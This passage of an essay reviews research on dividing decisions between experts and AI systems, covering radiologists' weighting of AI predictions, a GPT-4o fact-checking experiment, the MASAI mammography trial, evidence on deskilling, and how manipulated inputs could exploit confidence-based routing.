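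Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form,

log(her final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(her own odds).

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give full weight to her own reading (d = 1) and to whatever the AI's evidence added to it (b = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

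Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, and the AI then estimates 50%. On its own, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by nine. With the estimated weights, she would raise her answer to about 34%. If the AI detected something she missed, the right answer would be about 69%, so she raised hers too little. If it was responding to the same shadow, she had already taken that evidence into account, so the right answer would still be 20% and the AI's prediction made her estimate less accurate.

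Giving the AI too little weight can't do this by itself, because she would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this error, in which the overlap between the person's information and the AI's helps determine whether advice improves or impairs the decision. The error may also help reconcile this experiment with the one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists, because people can underuse a system overall and still follow it when it has nothing to add.

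Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If missing the finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As a miss becomes more costly, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about half. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction.

The calculation doesn't support withholding accurate information from experts in general. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more of them should see the prediction. The recommendation to withhold it therefore depends on mistakes that training might correct, though the experiment didn't test training. The recommendation also concerns an image classifier published in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to generative AI.

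### Dividing the cases

Two of the same researchers tested a division of cases directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

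The study's main quantity is V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI puts the probability of truth at x. The AI alone would be right about a share x or 1 − x of those statements, whichever is larger. Comparing V(x) with that share shows whether people or the AI should decide.

At x = 0.5, the AI was no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. Below 0.33 and above 0.69, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was uncertain, as theories about the incentive to check predict. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to estimate how accurate several arrangements would be.

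| Who decides | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| People who see GPT-4o's probability | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% |

A trial that compared only the conditions in the first and third rows would have found that assistance raised accuracy by six percentage points. The second row shows that the AI alone would have achieved nearly all of that gain. People added more when they judged only the uncertain statements, and showing them the AI's probability for those statements made almost no further difference.

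The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants, including all those in the table except GPT-4o alone. Accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. This is unusually good support for a proposed division of work, though the participants were members of the public and the statements had settled answers.

The fact-checkers resisted the AI because they were too sure of their own evidence, not because they distrusted the AI. They gave its probability about the right weight, whereas the radiologists gave the AI too little. But 29% of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false were true, so showing them how often they are wrong might achieve more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

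Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, without new participants. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though much less than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

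### A division of labour in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way of dividing mammogram reading between radiologists and an AI system, with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and half of the women had this standard reading. For the other half, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

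Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group had only slightly more false alarms (1.5% compared with 1.4%) and needed 44% fewer readings.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more doesn't by itself show that screening has improved. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. In the latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced them. It does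 meet the standard set in advance for showing that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of dividing the work, because it comes from real patients who were followed long enough to find many of the missed cancers. In the laboratory study, readers overlooked cancers that a tool had left unmarked. A single radiologist who knows that a mammogram has a low score might do the same, but interval cancers did not rise when the work was divided.

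The MASAI trial changed both who read each mammogram and what they saw, so it can't show which change helped. It had no group in which the AI decided alone. A person still read every image, which is much more cautious than letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so another programme might not get the same results.

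### Does assistance erode the skill that review needs?

A reviewer who relies on a system for years may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. If the hit rate of the reviewer in the break-even example fell from 60% to 45%, her check would be worthwhile only if the system erred in more than 10% of cases, instead of 7.7%. The system may also have improved in the meantime, which would make her check less likely to be useful.

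The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived, but in only 22.4% of the patients they still examined without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

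Critics replied that the tool may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they ever used it, so either their work had become worse even with help or something besides the tool had changed.

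Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. She may instead have got into the habit of searching less carefully, which would be easier to reverse. To separate a loss of skill from other changes at the centres, a study would need to include doctors who never had the tool during the same months, as in the trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose.

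Most experiments that make this comparison study learners. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse after it was taken away than students who had never had one, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

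These results suggest a greater danger for future experts than for current ones. A trainee who sees the system's answers from her first day may never develop the judgement that a senior colleague is slow to lose. Dividing cases between experts and the system could make this worse, since the system would take the easy ones on which beginners learn. A hospital could reserve some ordinary cases for people to read alone, which would give trainees practice and show whether anyone's skill was declining. If the system is better, the hospital would have to accept somewhat worse results on those cases.

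### When each arrangement makes sense

Replacing people with a system is most attractive where the system is clearly more accurate than the people available and they know little that it doesn't. Even a perfect combination of the radiologists' readings with the AI's would have scored only 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital would have to pay a radiologist to read every image for that gain. The estimated gain is even smaller for fact-checking with a recent model. But a small average gain can matter a great deal if the few errors that people correct are the most harmful ones, and none of these averages show whether they are.

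Augmentation makes most sense where the expert is better than the system overall or has decisive private information, as with the birds and the clinical histories. It can also help some people more than others. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who will improve, according to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital might therefore learn more about who will benefit by comparing radiologists' confidence with their actual accuracy than by looking at their years of experience.

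Dividing cases between people and a system requires the system's confidence to be a good guide to its accuracy. People need to do better than the system only where that confidence is low. The fact-checking experiment met both conditions, and MASAI shows that a cautious version can work in a hospital. The main risk is that the system's confident errors may never reach a person who could correct them.

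### Manipulated inputs

Almost all of these comparisons used unmanipulated inputs. One of the closest exceptions used fake hotel reviews, and people made the system's results worse. Another, by Groh and colleagues, used altered videos, and people who saw the detection program's prediction did better than either people or the program alone. Viewers were good at judging faces, but people had no comparable skill with hotel reviews.

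Inputs can also be unfamiliar without anyone having tampered with them. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who tested people and AI on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did no better than the AI alone, even though a person's broader knowledge ought to help most with such examples. The AI's accuracy on these examples may still overstate its accuracy on manipulated inputs, because a manipulator chooses cases that the system handles badly.

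Dividing cases by confidence gives a manipulator a clear target. A false statement that would normally get a probability of 50% goes to a person, but if its author rewords it so that the AI assigns it 80%, the system accepts it without human review. The method also relies on the adjustment that made GPT-4o's probabilities match the facts. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can repeat this adjustment as conditions slowly change, but a manipulator can change the cases quickly and selectively. MASAI's arrangement would be less exposed, because an image altered to get a low score would still reach one radiologist. She could catch a change that affects only the software's reading, though probably not a tumour skilfully removed from the image.

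An office that lets a system decide the cases it is confident about could still send a random share of them to experts. If applicants had slipped 100 forgeries past the system, and experts checked 10% of its confident decisions and caught 60% of the forgeries they saw, they would find about six. The rest would get through, but the office would learn from those six that the system is no longer as accurate as it was on past cases.
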